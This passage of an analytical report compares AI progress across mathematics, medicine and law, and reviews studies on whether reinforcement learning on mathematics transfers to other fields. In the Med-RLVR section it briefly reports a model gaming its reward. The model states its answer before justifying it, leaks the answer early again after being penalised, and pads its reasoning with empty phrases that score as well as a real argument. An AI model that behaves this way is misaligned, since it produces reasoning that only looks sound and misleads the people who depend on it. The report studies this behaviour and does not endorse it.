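| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The correction lowers GPT-4's rank among lawyers but does not reduce its 85-point lead over GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did far better on multiple-choice questions than on essays, and Martínez doubts that the essay marks are sound. GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on two other writing exams, AP English Literature and the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test.

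Verifiers probably did not produce the multiple-choice scores, so a lack of verifiers for essays probably does not explain this gap. OpenAI found that GPT-4 answered multiple-choice exam questions equally well, on average, before and after its training on human feedback, and concluded that the ability came mainly from pretraining. Exam scores in medicine and law could therefore rise quickly before RLVR became common.

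### Did larger models favour recall?

Professional exams reward memory, and larger models can store more facts, so scale alone might have improved results in medicine and law more than in mathematics. The clearest evidence predates GPT-4. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues trained six models, ranging from 44 million to 280 billion weights, on the same mix and amount of text. Across 152 tasks, size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and identifying toxic language, and less with logical and mathematical reasoning.

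Differences in marking can't explain that result, because pretraining uses no verifier and most of the tasks were multiple choice. The training text is a more likely cause. Nearly half of it came from a collection of web pages and 27% from books, while only 3% came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Model size also mattered less than it first appeared. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, note that scaling seemed to help knowledge-heavy tasks more than reasoning tasks until researchers began asking models to reason step by step, which greatly improved reasoning results. They tested models on MedQA, which has four-option questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. A small GPT-3 model scored 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the largest basic version scored 40.2%. Codex, a model of the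 same size that OpenAI had also trained on code, scored 52.9%. Choosing the most common of 100 sampled answers raised Codex's score to 60.2%, just above the pass mark.

The jump from 40.2% to 52.9% came without a larger model. It is an early hint that training on code might improve performance in medicine, although Codex was also a later model and differed in other ways. GPT-4 then reached 86.1%, but OpenAI disclosed neither its size nor its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of that gain came from scale.

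Scale improved recall more than mathematics in the experiment by Rae and colleagues, but it did not make law easy. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, found that the models of the time did especially badly in law and morality and also had trouble with calculation.

### Reasoning models, subject by subject

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely used reasoning model. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (September 2024), OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, a general model released four months earlier. The share of problems solved on AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from roughly 10% to 74%, which multiplies the odds of solving a problem by more than 20. The Codeforces rating rose from 808 to 1,673. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so this rise multiplies them by more than 100.

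The same comparison included GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions that scientists wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Physics rose from 59.5% to 92.8%, chemistry from 40.2% to 64.7% and biology from 61.6% to 69.2%. The odds of a correct answer rose by factors of 8.8, 2.7 and 1.4 respectively. Marking is equally easy in all three subjects, so it can't explain the difference. Training could explain it if practice at mathematics helps most with questions that require calculation. The biology result is weak evidence, though, because it rests on only 19 questions.

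Models also improved more in mathematics than in physics. *DOoM* (2025) set models Russian olympiad-style problems in both subjects. GPT-4o scored 43.2% in mathematics and 24.5% in physics, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored 87.4% and 58.2%. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 9.1 in mathematics and 4.3 in physics. The difference was smaller for Anthropic's models. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the odds rose by a factor of 2.4 in mathematics and 1.7 in physics. The paper attributes the gap between the subjects to the large amount of formal mathematics on the internet. That may explain why mathematics started ahead, but not why its lead grew, unless developers had also added more mathematical text to the training data.

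More recent olympiad results do not follow the order from formal to informal fields. In *ScienceArena* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 89.5% of the marks in physics, 86.3% in chemistry and 95.1% in biology. The best models beat the human winner's score in physics and biology, but a substantial gap remained on the hardest chemistry exams. Biology is the least formal of the three fields, but its olympiad exams include many questions with definite answers.

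MMLU is broader, because it covers the professions as well as the sciences. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses 4,272 models on it and finds that accuracy drops considerably in subjects such as abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, where the average model got most questions wrong. The order is different for more capable models. Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions in March and April 2026 for *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*. Accuracy was lowest in the applied and professional subjects (82.8%) and highest in the humanities (92.2%), with formal reasoning in between.

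Professional subjects now score lowest instead of mathematics, as the hypothesis predicts. The high score in the humanities is harder to reconcile with it. However, the two studies group the subjects differently, and MMLU questions in every subject have an answer key.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) tested models on generating research ideas in ten sciences, a task with no answer key in any of them. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Pro, scores rose from 25.9 to 55.0 in mathematics, from 30.8 to 57.2 in physics and from 26.2 to 52.4 in the life sciences. If the scores are treated as percentages, the odds rose by factors of 3.5, 3.0 and 3.1. Chemistry and energy science gained more than mathematics. Mathematics therefore had no special advantage on this kind of task, which suggests that its lead elsewhere depends as much on the type of question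 as on the subject. GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5 in all ten sciences, so progress was also uneven over time.

### Medicine without an answer key: HealthBench

In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, which marks open-ended medical advice. It contains 5,000 conversations, and the model has to write the next reply to a patient or a health professional. A group of 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, for a total of 48,562 criteria. Each criterion describes something a reply should do or avoid and carries between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score for one conversation is:

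score = points earned / sum of all positive points available

Suppose a patient describes crushing chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and 5 for plain language, and it subtracts 8 for suggesting an antacid and rest. A reply that advises an ambulance in plain language but also suggests an antacid and rest earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 of 20 possible points, or 35%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. This score is less objective than a mathematics score because physicians do not always agree on whether a reply meets a criterion.

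OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025. The odds rose by a factor of 2.5 from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and by a factor of 3.2 from GPT-4o to o3. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the best score rose from 32% with o3 to 46% with GPT-5 in August 2025, which multiplied the odds by 1.8 in about four months.

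Open-ended medical advice therefore improved faster after reasoning models arrived, even though it has no answer key. The improvement could have transferred from training on mathematics and code. It could also come from training directly on health conversations graded with similar rubrics, or from longer replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion.

### Law since the bar exam

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top human scorers on four Indian multiple-choice law exams. On the postgraduate law admission test, GPT-3.5 Turbo earned 72% of the top scorer's marks and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 116%. On the exam for junior judges in Delhi, the figures were 53% and 112%. Gemini beat the top human scorer on all four exams, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored far below. Models have therefore made large gains on law questions with answer keys, although past papers are public and may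 have been in the training text.

Written answers lagged again. Without knowing which answers came from a model, five lawyers marked papers from the exam for advocates who file cases in India's Supreme Court. On the practice and procedure paper, Gemini's answers averaged 68.4 and the human answers 81.6. All five markers put the human ahead, by between half a mark and 30 marks. This resembles GPT-4's result on the bar exam, where its essays were much weaker than its multiple-choice answers.

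### FrontierMath Tier 4

No record in medicine or law matches the latest one in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, and contains research problems whose final answers a program can check. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated.

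The two sets of problems differ because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026). Such errors could have lowered the earlier scores, but they could not have produced a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

The odds are a poor measure of how large the rise was. A score of 97.6% means 42 of 43 problems, or odds of 42, compared with about 0.05 in 2025, so the odds rose by a factor of about 800. With one more mistake the factor would be about 390, and with a perfect score it would be infinite. Near 100% on a small test, a single problem can change this factor more than a year of progress does in another field.

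### One table for several fields

The middle of the scale allows a steadier comparison. All the rows below start from GPT-4o, though the later models differ.

| Test | Later model | Change in score | Points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics (*DOoM*) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% to 87.4% | 44 | 9.1 |
| Olympiad physics (*DOoM*) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.5% to 58.2% | 34 | 4.3 |
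| Physics (GPQA) | o1 | 59.5% to 92.8% | 33 | 8.8 |
| Open-ended medical advice (HealthBench) | o3 | 32% to 60% | 28 | 3.2 |
| Chemistry (GPQA) | o1 | 40.2% to 64.7% | 25 | 2.7 |
| Biology (GPQA) | o1 | 61.6% to 69.2% | 8 | 1.4 |

Physics gained almost the same number of points on both tests, but one gain is twice as large as the other when measured in odds. Mathematics gained 1.6 times as much as medical advice in points, and nearly three times as much in odds.

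The figures at the top of the table support the hypothesis more than those in the middle. Medical advice, which no program can check against an answer key, gained more than chemistry and biology, which have answer keys. The comparison is rough because o3 is newer than o1 and a HealthBench score counts rubric points instead of right answers. Still, the fields do not seem to divide simply into checkable ones that advance and others that do not.

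### Other differences between the fields

Fields also differ in how hard their questions are, but the way a benchmark's questions are chosen can hide this. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, excluded any that a leading model could answer in testing (University of Sydney, 2026). Models therefore started near zero in every subject, however much they already knew about it.

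The best overall score then rose from 8.3% with o1 at the launch in early 2025 to 48.4% with Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The odds of a correct answer rose about tenfold, but the total weights some subjects much more than others. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that mathematics makes up 45% of the questions, biology and medicine 10%, and the humanities and social sciences 9%. A model that scored 65% in mathematics and 35% in everything else would also get about 48% overall. Some of the reference answers are also wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 faulty ones among 99 physics questions.

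MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, is too easy for current models. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 92.38% on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Law makes up about 9% of the questions, so a model could score 75% in law and 94% elsewhere and still reach that total.

The mix of questions also affects comparisons between subjects on MMLU-Pro. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) found that GPT-4o scored over 70% in mathematics and physics, while scores in law and engineering were consistently lower. Law was therefore behind before o1 appeared, but so was engineering, even though it involves calculations and definite answers. Wenhu Chen, presenting the benchmark at the NeurIPS conference, showed that 902 of its 969 engineering questions were new, while all 1,101 law questions and all 818 health questions came from the original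 MMLU. New questions with long calculations lowered the engineering score, whereas law became harder because of the extra answer options.

Older questions are more likely to be in the training text. On MMLU-Pro, this contamination should favour law and health, so it can't explain why law was behind. On GSM8K, it favours mathematics. Contamination is a concern even for FrontierMath, which keeps most of its problems private, because OpenAI funded its creation and had access to many of them.

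Benchmark records don't show training effort, and developers do not publish how much computation or how many expert-written examples they devote to each field. A company might train more on mathematics and code because a program can check the answers, or because customers pay for code and olympiad medals attract attention. Karpathy's "labs care" amendment allows for either motive. Both would produce the same rise in scores, so only controlled training experiments can separate them.

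## Training experiments: from mathematics and code to medicine and law

Researchers test whether practice at mathematics makes a model better at medicine or law by training a copy of the model only on mathematics and giving both versions the same medical or legal questions. If the trained copy does no better than the original, its gains are limited to the checkable field, as the transfer claim predicts.

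Experiments of this kind seemed to give conflicting results. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that gains from mathematics and code did not carry over to subjects such as medicine and law. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) concluded that they carry over widely if the model learns by reinforcement learning. The papers' individual test scores are closer than these conclusions suggest.

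### Eighteen models before and after reinforcement learning

Hu and colleagues first studied models that other developers had trained. They collected 466 candidates from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 18 that had gone through reinforcement learning on published data. Fourteen of these had trained on mathematics, code or both, two on finance, one on following instructions and one on chat. The models had 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They compared each one with its base model, which here means the same model just before reinforcement learning.

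The 16 tests covered mathematics (four), coding (seven) and a group that Hu and colleagues call knowledge-intensive reasoning (five). This last group consists of:

- PubMedQA, on the findings of biomedical research papers
- MedQA, on medical exam questions
- LegalBench, on legal reasoning
- FinBench, on financial problems
- TabFact, on whether a table supports a statement

A program marked all of them, so the study tests transfer between subjects but not transfer from checkable work to work that no program can mark.

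On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 percentage points in the field they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in other fields. The models trained on mathematics or code gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in coding, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive tests. Training on either mathematics or code also improved results in the other. Models trained only on code, for example, gained 9.49 points in coding and 15.44 in mathematics.

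These averages depend heavily on two models from the Absolute Zero series, which gained 30 and 25 points in coding. The other 16 models lost an average of 0.2 points in their own field and 3.7 points elsewhere. Eight of the 18 did worse in the field they had practised. One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues cut off every answer at about 16,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes), which would lower the scores of models that had learned to reason at greater length.

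### One model, three kinds of practice

The 18 models differed in their training data, methods and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They made three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They used GRPO to train each copy on 40,000 questions, going through them once. One copy got mathematics problems, another got coding problems, and the third got questions from other subjects, excluding fact-recall questions. A manual check found that 94% of the marks were right in mathematics, 99% in coding and 97% in the other subjects, so poor marking can't explain a difference between the copies.

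The table gives the scores, in per cent, on the five knowledge-intensive tests and three of the others.

| Test | Before | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
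| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| TabFact (tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 3.1 points overall and lowered the combined score on everything else by 1.8. In odds, these changes are factors of 1.19 in mathematics and 0.93 elsewhere. None of the three copies made a statistically significant gain across the fields it was not trained on.

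The third copy, which practised on knowledge questions, improved significantly in mathematics but scored lower on the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills of structured reasoning, so practising it helps with both. That would explain the gain in mathematics but not the lower knowledge scores. The copy did learn from its practice questions, since its average reward rose by 71% during training. A simpler explanation is that the "knowledge-intensive" category covers everything that is neither mathematics nor code, and practice on one part of it did not prepare the model for the rest.

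FinBench, the finance test, accounts for most of the decline in scores. Without it, the simple average of the other four tests barely changed after training on mathematics or code, and fell by 0.8 points after training on knowledge questions. In medicine, PubMedQA scores rose in all three copies while MedQA scores fell in all three, so "no transfer to medicine" is too simple a summary even of this experiment.

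### Similar steps and transfer

According to Hu and colleagues, practice carries over when two fields require similar patterns of reasoning. To measure similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 test questions, and GPT-4o labelled every step of its reasoning as planning, carrying out an operation, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of fields using the Jeffreys divergence:

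J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of steps of type i in one field and qᵢ is the share in the other. Two fields with the same mix of steps have a divergence of 0. If planning makes up 20% of the steps in one field and 10% in the other, it adds (0.2 − 0.1) × ln 2 ≈ 0.07 to the divergence.

The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive tests, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge-intensive tests. This fits the finding that training on either mathematics or code helps with the other. It also implies that training on mathematics should help with medicine, law and finance more than training on code does, but in the controlled experiment the simple average of the five knowledge-intensive tests fell by 1.4 points after training on mathematics and by 0.8 after training on code. A tally of step types also does not capture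 what the steps are about. Listing the possible causes of chest pain and listing the possible values of an integer are both case analysis, but they require different facts.

### Scores below chance

Some of the scores in the study are too low to measure knowledge or reasoning. The most striking examples come from Fino1-8B, a model trained on finance. In Hu and colleagues' full results, its score fell from 32.6% before training to 12.8% after on PubMedQA, and from 61.1% to 28.7% on LegalBench. Their discussion gives the PubMedQA scores as 3.26% and 1.28%, probably because of misplaced decimal points, and misprints the LegalBench scores as 6.42% and 4.84%.

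Even 12.8% is suspiciously low, because PubMedQA questions are answered with yes, no or maybe, so random guessing should score about a third. After training on mathematics and code, another model, Skywork-o1-Open, fell from 26.6% to 2.5% on MedQA and from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where random guessing would score about 50%. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 46.4% to 79.8%. A model that had only lost medical knowledge would still score about as well as random guessing. Most likely, the model stopped giving its choices in a form that the marking program could read.

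The same problem can make training look more effective than it was. The Absolute Zero model with 7 billion weights solved 0.5% of the simple Python exercises in the MBPP benchmark before training and 76.8% afterwards. The version with 14 billion weights went from 5.2% to 40.1% on MedQA after practising only code. These models had probably learned to present an answer properly, which is useful but is not medical expertise.

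DeepCoder-14B, which was trained on code, is a better guide because it scored well above chance both before and after training. Its scores barely changed in medicine (from 77.5% to 77.9% on PubMedQA and from 78.1% to 79.1% on MedQA) or law (from 81.9% to 82.1% on LegalBench). On FinBench, however, its score fell from 72.0% to 50.0%.

The controlled experiment has a similar weakness. Its starting model scored 26.1% on MedQA, close to guessing, and a model that lacks the medical facts can't show that it has learned to reason about them. The result also varied between runs. When Hu and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems in a longer run, it scored 30.8% on MedQA after one pass through the problems, compared with 23.3% in the main experiment. That 7.5-point gap is larger than the 2.8-point loss in the main experiment. The MedQA score rose in every other version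 of this model that they trained on mathematics alone.

They also repeated the mathematics training with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its score rose from 20.1% to 53.5% on MedQA and from 46.7% to 51.8% on PubMedQA. Its overall score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, which was statistically significant. The 33-point gain on MedQA almost certainly reflects better answer formatting more than new medical skill. Even so, this run does not support the conclusion that practice in mathematics fails to carry over to other fields.

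Hu and colleagues count this result as support because they compare the gain in mathematics with the gain elsewhere. The gap between the two was 5.1 points for the Llama model and 4.9 for the original one. But outside mathematics, the original model lost 1.8 points while the Llama model gained 1.4. The similar gaps show that practice helps most in the field practised, but not whether other fields gain or lose.

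### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found that the training method was the best predictor of whether gains carried over to other tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of them.

They checked this with a controlled experiment that trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, on 47,000 mathematics problems. The first copy learned by GRPO. The second learned by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions with long chains of thought. The third imitated solutions the larger model wrote without such chains. The table compares the first two copies.

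| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

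To sum up such results, Huan and colleagues devised a Transferability Index. They first calculate the relative gain on each test:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They average these gains over the tests in a group, then divide by the average for mathematics:

Transferability Index = (average relative gain in the other group / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

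An index of 100 means the other group improved by the same proportion as mathematics, and a negative index means it got worse while mathematics improved.

A test with a very low starting score can dominate the index. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the relative gain was 511% on ACPBench and 7% on HeadQA. The four "other reasoning" tests, which also include GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, had an average gain of 148%, compared with 176% in mathematics. That makes the index about 84, close to the published 79.6. Without ACPBench, it would be 15. Since all three copies scored between 65% and 70% on ACPBench, the untrained model had probably failed to answer its multiple-choice questions in the required form.

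The index can also be high just because a model made little progress in mathematics. The copy that imitated short solutions improved by only 18% in mathematics, and its index for other reasoning was 741.5, far above that of the copy that learned the most.

The published index for the copy that imitated long reasoning is 68.6, but recalculating it from the published test scores gives about 86. With that figure, reinforcement learning has no advantage on the group of four tests. But without ACPBench, reinforcement learning has an index of 15, compared with roughly zero for imitation. Reinforcement learning therefore transferred better, but by much less than the headline index suggests.

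Reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation is clearer on tasks that need little reasoning. The copy that imitated long reasoning lost 27 points on IFEval, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning gained slightly. Huan and colleagues attribute this to how much each method changes the model. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models give every possible next token the same probability. On IFEval, the divergence from the untrained model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of short solutions.

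In one of their examples, they asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting. The copy trained by reinforcement learning wrote an ordinary resignation letter. The copy trained to imitate long reasoning went back and forth over the instructions, with more than 3,000 tokens of repetition.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, is another possible cause. Huan and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. The two methods normally need different rates, but an experiment that changes both the method and the rate can't separate their effects.

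In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in more basic skills, using a benchmark they built to test calculation, listing all possible cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and spotting errors in reasoning. Reinforcement learning left a model fairly balanced across these skills, while imitation improved a few and made others worse than before training. Both methods changed a similar proportion of the model's weights, so Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method rewards. Their study shares an author, a base model and a training method with Huan and colleagues' experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. It covers mathematics, science, coding and everyday requests but not medicine or law.

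### Healthcare exams in Huan's experiments

HeadQA, which uses questions from Spanish exams for healthcare specialists, is the only health test in Huan and colleagues' study. The copy of Qwen3-14B-Base trained by reinforcement learning gained 2.6 points on it, and both copies trained by imitation lost almost 3. Five existing models that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics did not consistently gain, changing by −4.3, −0.4, +0.1, +0.8 and +1.1 points. The average change across all six reinforcement-learning models is almost exactly zero.

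Training by imitation did worse, with eight of nine existing models or larger training runs that used supervised fine-tuning losing points on HeadQA. General-Reasoner had the largest gain from any method, 6.4 points. It was trained by reinforcement learning on problems from many subjects, including chemistry and business, so training on mathematics alone can't explain the gain.

HeadQA may be a poor measure of what these models know about medicine. Alibaba's own reasoning version of Qwen3-14B scored 35.2% on it, below the untrained base model. Yet Hu and colleagues measured 82.5% for Qwen3-14B on MedQA, another set of medical exam questions. This large gap suggests the HeadQA set-up let the model use little of its knowledge.

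### Mathematics practice in a medical study

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focused more on medicine in *X-REASONER*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights that accepts text and images, by reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics questions. The model had already learned to follow instructions, so it was less likely than an untuned model to score higher just by learning how to present an answer.

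After training on mathematics, the model's score on the health questions in MMLU-Pro rose from 47.8% to 50.7%. That is about 24 more correct answers out of 818, and part of the gain could be luck. Scores also rose on two tests that combine medical questions with images, from 57.4% to 58.4% on OmniMedVQA and from 41.8% to 44.4% on a picture quiz from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Reinforcement learning on medical exam questions raised the MMLU-Pro health score to 53.6%, so training on mathematics produced about half the gain of training on medicine itself.

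Longer answers do not explain the benefit. Training on mathematics lengthened the model's answers to the health questions from an average of 105 words to 166, but training on medicine shortened them to 87 words, and the score was higher. Liu and colleagues call mathematics an "anchor domain" because it improved both subjects, whereas medical training did not consistently improve mathematics. The evidence for this difference is mixed, since the model trained on medicine scored slightly lower on GSM8K but gained 1.5 points on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures.

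The finished X-Reasoner reached 53.1% on the health questions, but Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned it before the reinforcement learning on 114,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. These covered coding and science as well as mathematics, so the result doesn't show transfer from mathematics alone. The fine-tuning by itself raised the model's health score to 50.4% and its MedQA score from 50.5% to 55.2%. Imitating worked solutions therefore helped with medicine in this study, contrary to what Huan and colleagues found.

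One reason may be that Liu and colleagues made sure their model finished its answers. In an earlier experiment, after they fine-tuned the model on worked medical solutions, it never stopped reasoning on about 17% of questions. They fixed this by inserting a stop signal once an answer reached a set length, which raised the score on the MMLU-Pro health questions from 49.0% to 54.2%. The model had scored 47.8% before any training, so the stop signal increased the measured gain from 1.2 points to 6.4.

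The resignation email suggests that Huan and colleagues' imitation model had a similar fault. If many of its answers ran on like this, some of the apparent loss of knowledge may be a failure to stop. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned at one-fifth of Huan and colleagues' learning rate, so their model was less likely to lose existing knowledge.

### Why the medical results differ

The next table brings together medical exam scores from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

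| Study and starting model | Medical test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, main run | MedQA | 26.1% | 23.3% |
| The same model, longer run after one pass | MedQA | 26.1% | 30.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MedQA | 20.1% | 53.5% |
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HeadQA | 38.4% | 34.1% |
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base | HeadQA | 37.6% | 40.2% |
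| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro health questions | 47.8% | 50.7% |

The starting model probably matters most. The small DeepSeek model had already learned from a stronger model how to reason. If practice at reasoning helps with medicine, the small model's "before" score already included some of that benefit. Qwen3-14B-Base had not had this training, so it had more to gain, both in reasoning and in giving a readable answer. Size matters too, because a model needs medical knowledge before it can reason with it.

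The amount of practice explains less. Hu and colleagues' main run used each of its 40,000 problems once, and Huan and colleagues' run drew about 72,000 problems, counting repeats. In Hu and colleagues' longer run, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points after 100 training steps to 4.7 after 1,200, while the loss elsewhere grew from 0.3 to 1.5. Both medical scores ended above their starting values, so that loss came from other subjects.

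The most credible medical results range from no change to a gain of about 3 points. In the experiments by Huan and Liu and their colleagues, training on mathematics multiplied the odds of answering a health question correctly by about 1.12. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer on MATH-500 by 4.7. These results support the moderate form of the transfer claim, that most of the gain stays close to the field a model has practised. The stricter form, that none of the gain reaches medicine, is harder to defend.

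All of these medical questions had an answer key. A model might get better at choosing among listed diagnoses without getting better at deciding which tests to order or how to explain a risk to a patient. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test open-ended writing or dialogue. The models were also small by current standards, the largest having 32 billion weights compared with a trillion for Ring-Zero. Training a much larger model for much longer could have different effects.

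### The evidence on law

There is much less evidence on law. Of these four studies, only Hu and colleagues' includes a legal test, and it relies on a single benchmark, LegalBench. LegalBench consists mostly of short tasks with a fixed answer, such as deciding whether a contract clause has a particular effect. It does not test whether a model can advise a client or write a brief.

In the controlled experiment, the LegalBench score stayed within half a point of its starting 58.6% after all three kinds of practice. After the longer mathematics run, it was within 0.2 points of the starting score. The Llama model's MedQA score more than doubled, but its LegalBench score went from 58.7% to 58.5%.

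This stability could mean that practice at mathematics has no effect on legal reasoning. But two small models from different companies, with different training, started surprisingly close together, within 0.1 points. Both may have relied on a simple shortcut, such as choosing the more common answer, that training on mathematics did not change. LegalBench can distinguish stronger models, since DeepCoder-14B scored 82.1%, but it may not register small improvements in weak ones.

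Results were similar for the 14 existing models trained on mathematics or code. After training, eight scored higher on LegalBench and six scored lower, but nine of the 14 changed by about 3 points or less. The largest losses, 27 and 44 points, were in Skywork-o1-Open and the Absolute Zero model with 7 billion weights, the same two models whose other scores suggest unreadable answers. The largest mathematics-trained model, OREAL-32B, went from 68.9% to 69.0%.

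Training on mathematics and code has therefore not been shown to help models with law, even on questions with fixed answers. But this finding comes from one benchmark and from models with at most 32 billion weights, so it is weak evidence that larger models would not benefit.

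## Training experiments: checkable questions within medicine and law

Training on mathematics raised models' medical exam scores by about 3 points at best. A more direct approach is to train a model on medicine or law itself, using questions with an answer key. If that works, AI's slower progress in medicine probably has more to do with how few real medical problems have an answer key than with the subject itself.

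### Rewarding the right letter

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model with 3 billion weights, on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from MedQA. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong letter and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. They gave the model no worked solutions. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same questions to give the right letter.

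The two copies scored about the same on new MedQA questions. On the 818 health questions in MMLU-Pro, which neither had practised, the copy trained by reinforcement learning got roughly 65 more right, a lead of about 8 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning taught shortcuts that worked only on MedQA. However, the fine-tuned copy had learned to answer without reasoning, so the experiment doesn't compare reinforcement learning with imitating good worked solutions.

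The reasoning the model developed was thin. Partway through training, it began to give its answer first and justify it afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues penalized this, it revealed the answer early in other ways. It never checked its own work, which models trained on mathematics often do. In one example, about a man with chest pain, it chose the drug clopidogrel and dismissed the four alternatives by repeating that each was "not the best choice for this patient". This response earns the same reward as a real argument would, because both end in the same letter.

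### Rewards for lucky guesses

A short list of options also means that the model earns some rewards by luck. Suppose each question has four options. The model reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts and always gets those right, and in the rest it guesses at random. In 100 attempts it earns 40 rewards by sound reasoning and 60 / 4 = 15 by guessing. Guesses therefore bring in 15 of its 55 rewards, or 27%. In general, if s is the share of attempts with sound reasoning and n is the number of options:

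share of rewards from guessing = ((1 − s) / n) / (s + (1 − s) / n)

| Attempts with sound reasoning | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 69% | 47% |
| 40% | 43% | 27% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 6% | 2% |

The problem is worst early in training and on yes-or-no questions, which are common in legal benchmarks. Random guessing by itself only slows learning. With four options, all of the sound attempts and a quarter of the unsound ones match the answer key, so the reward gap between them is 0.75. In the 40% example, the model would need about 1.8 times as many samples as it would with a perfect judge of its reasoning.

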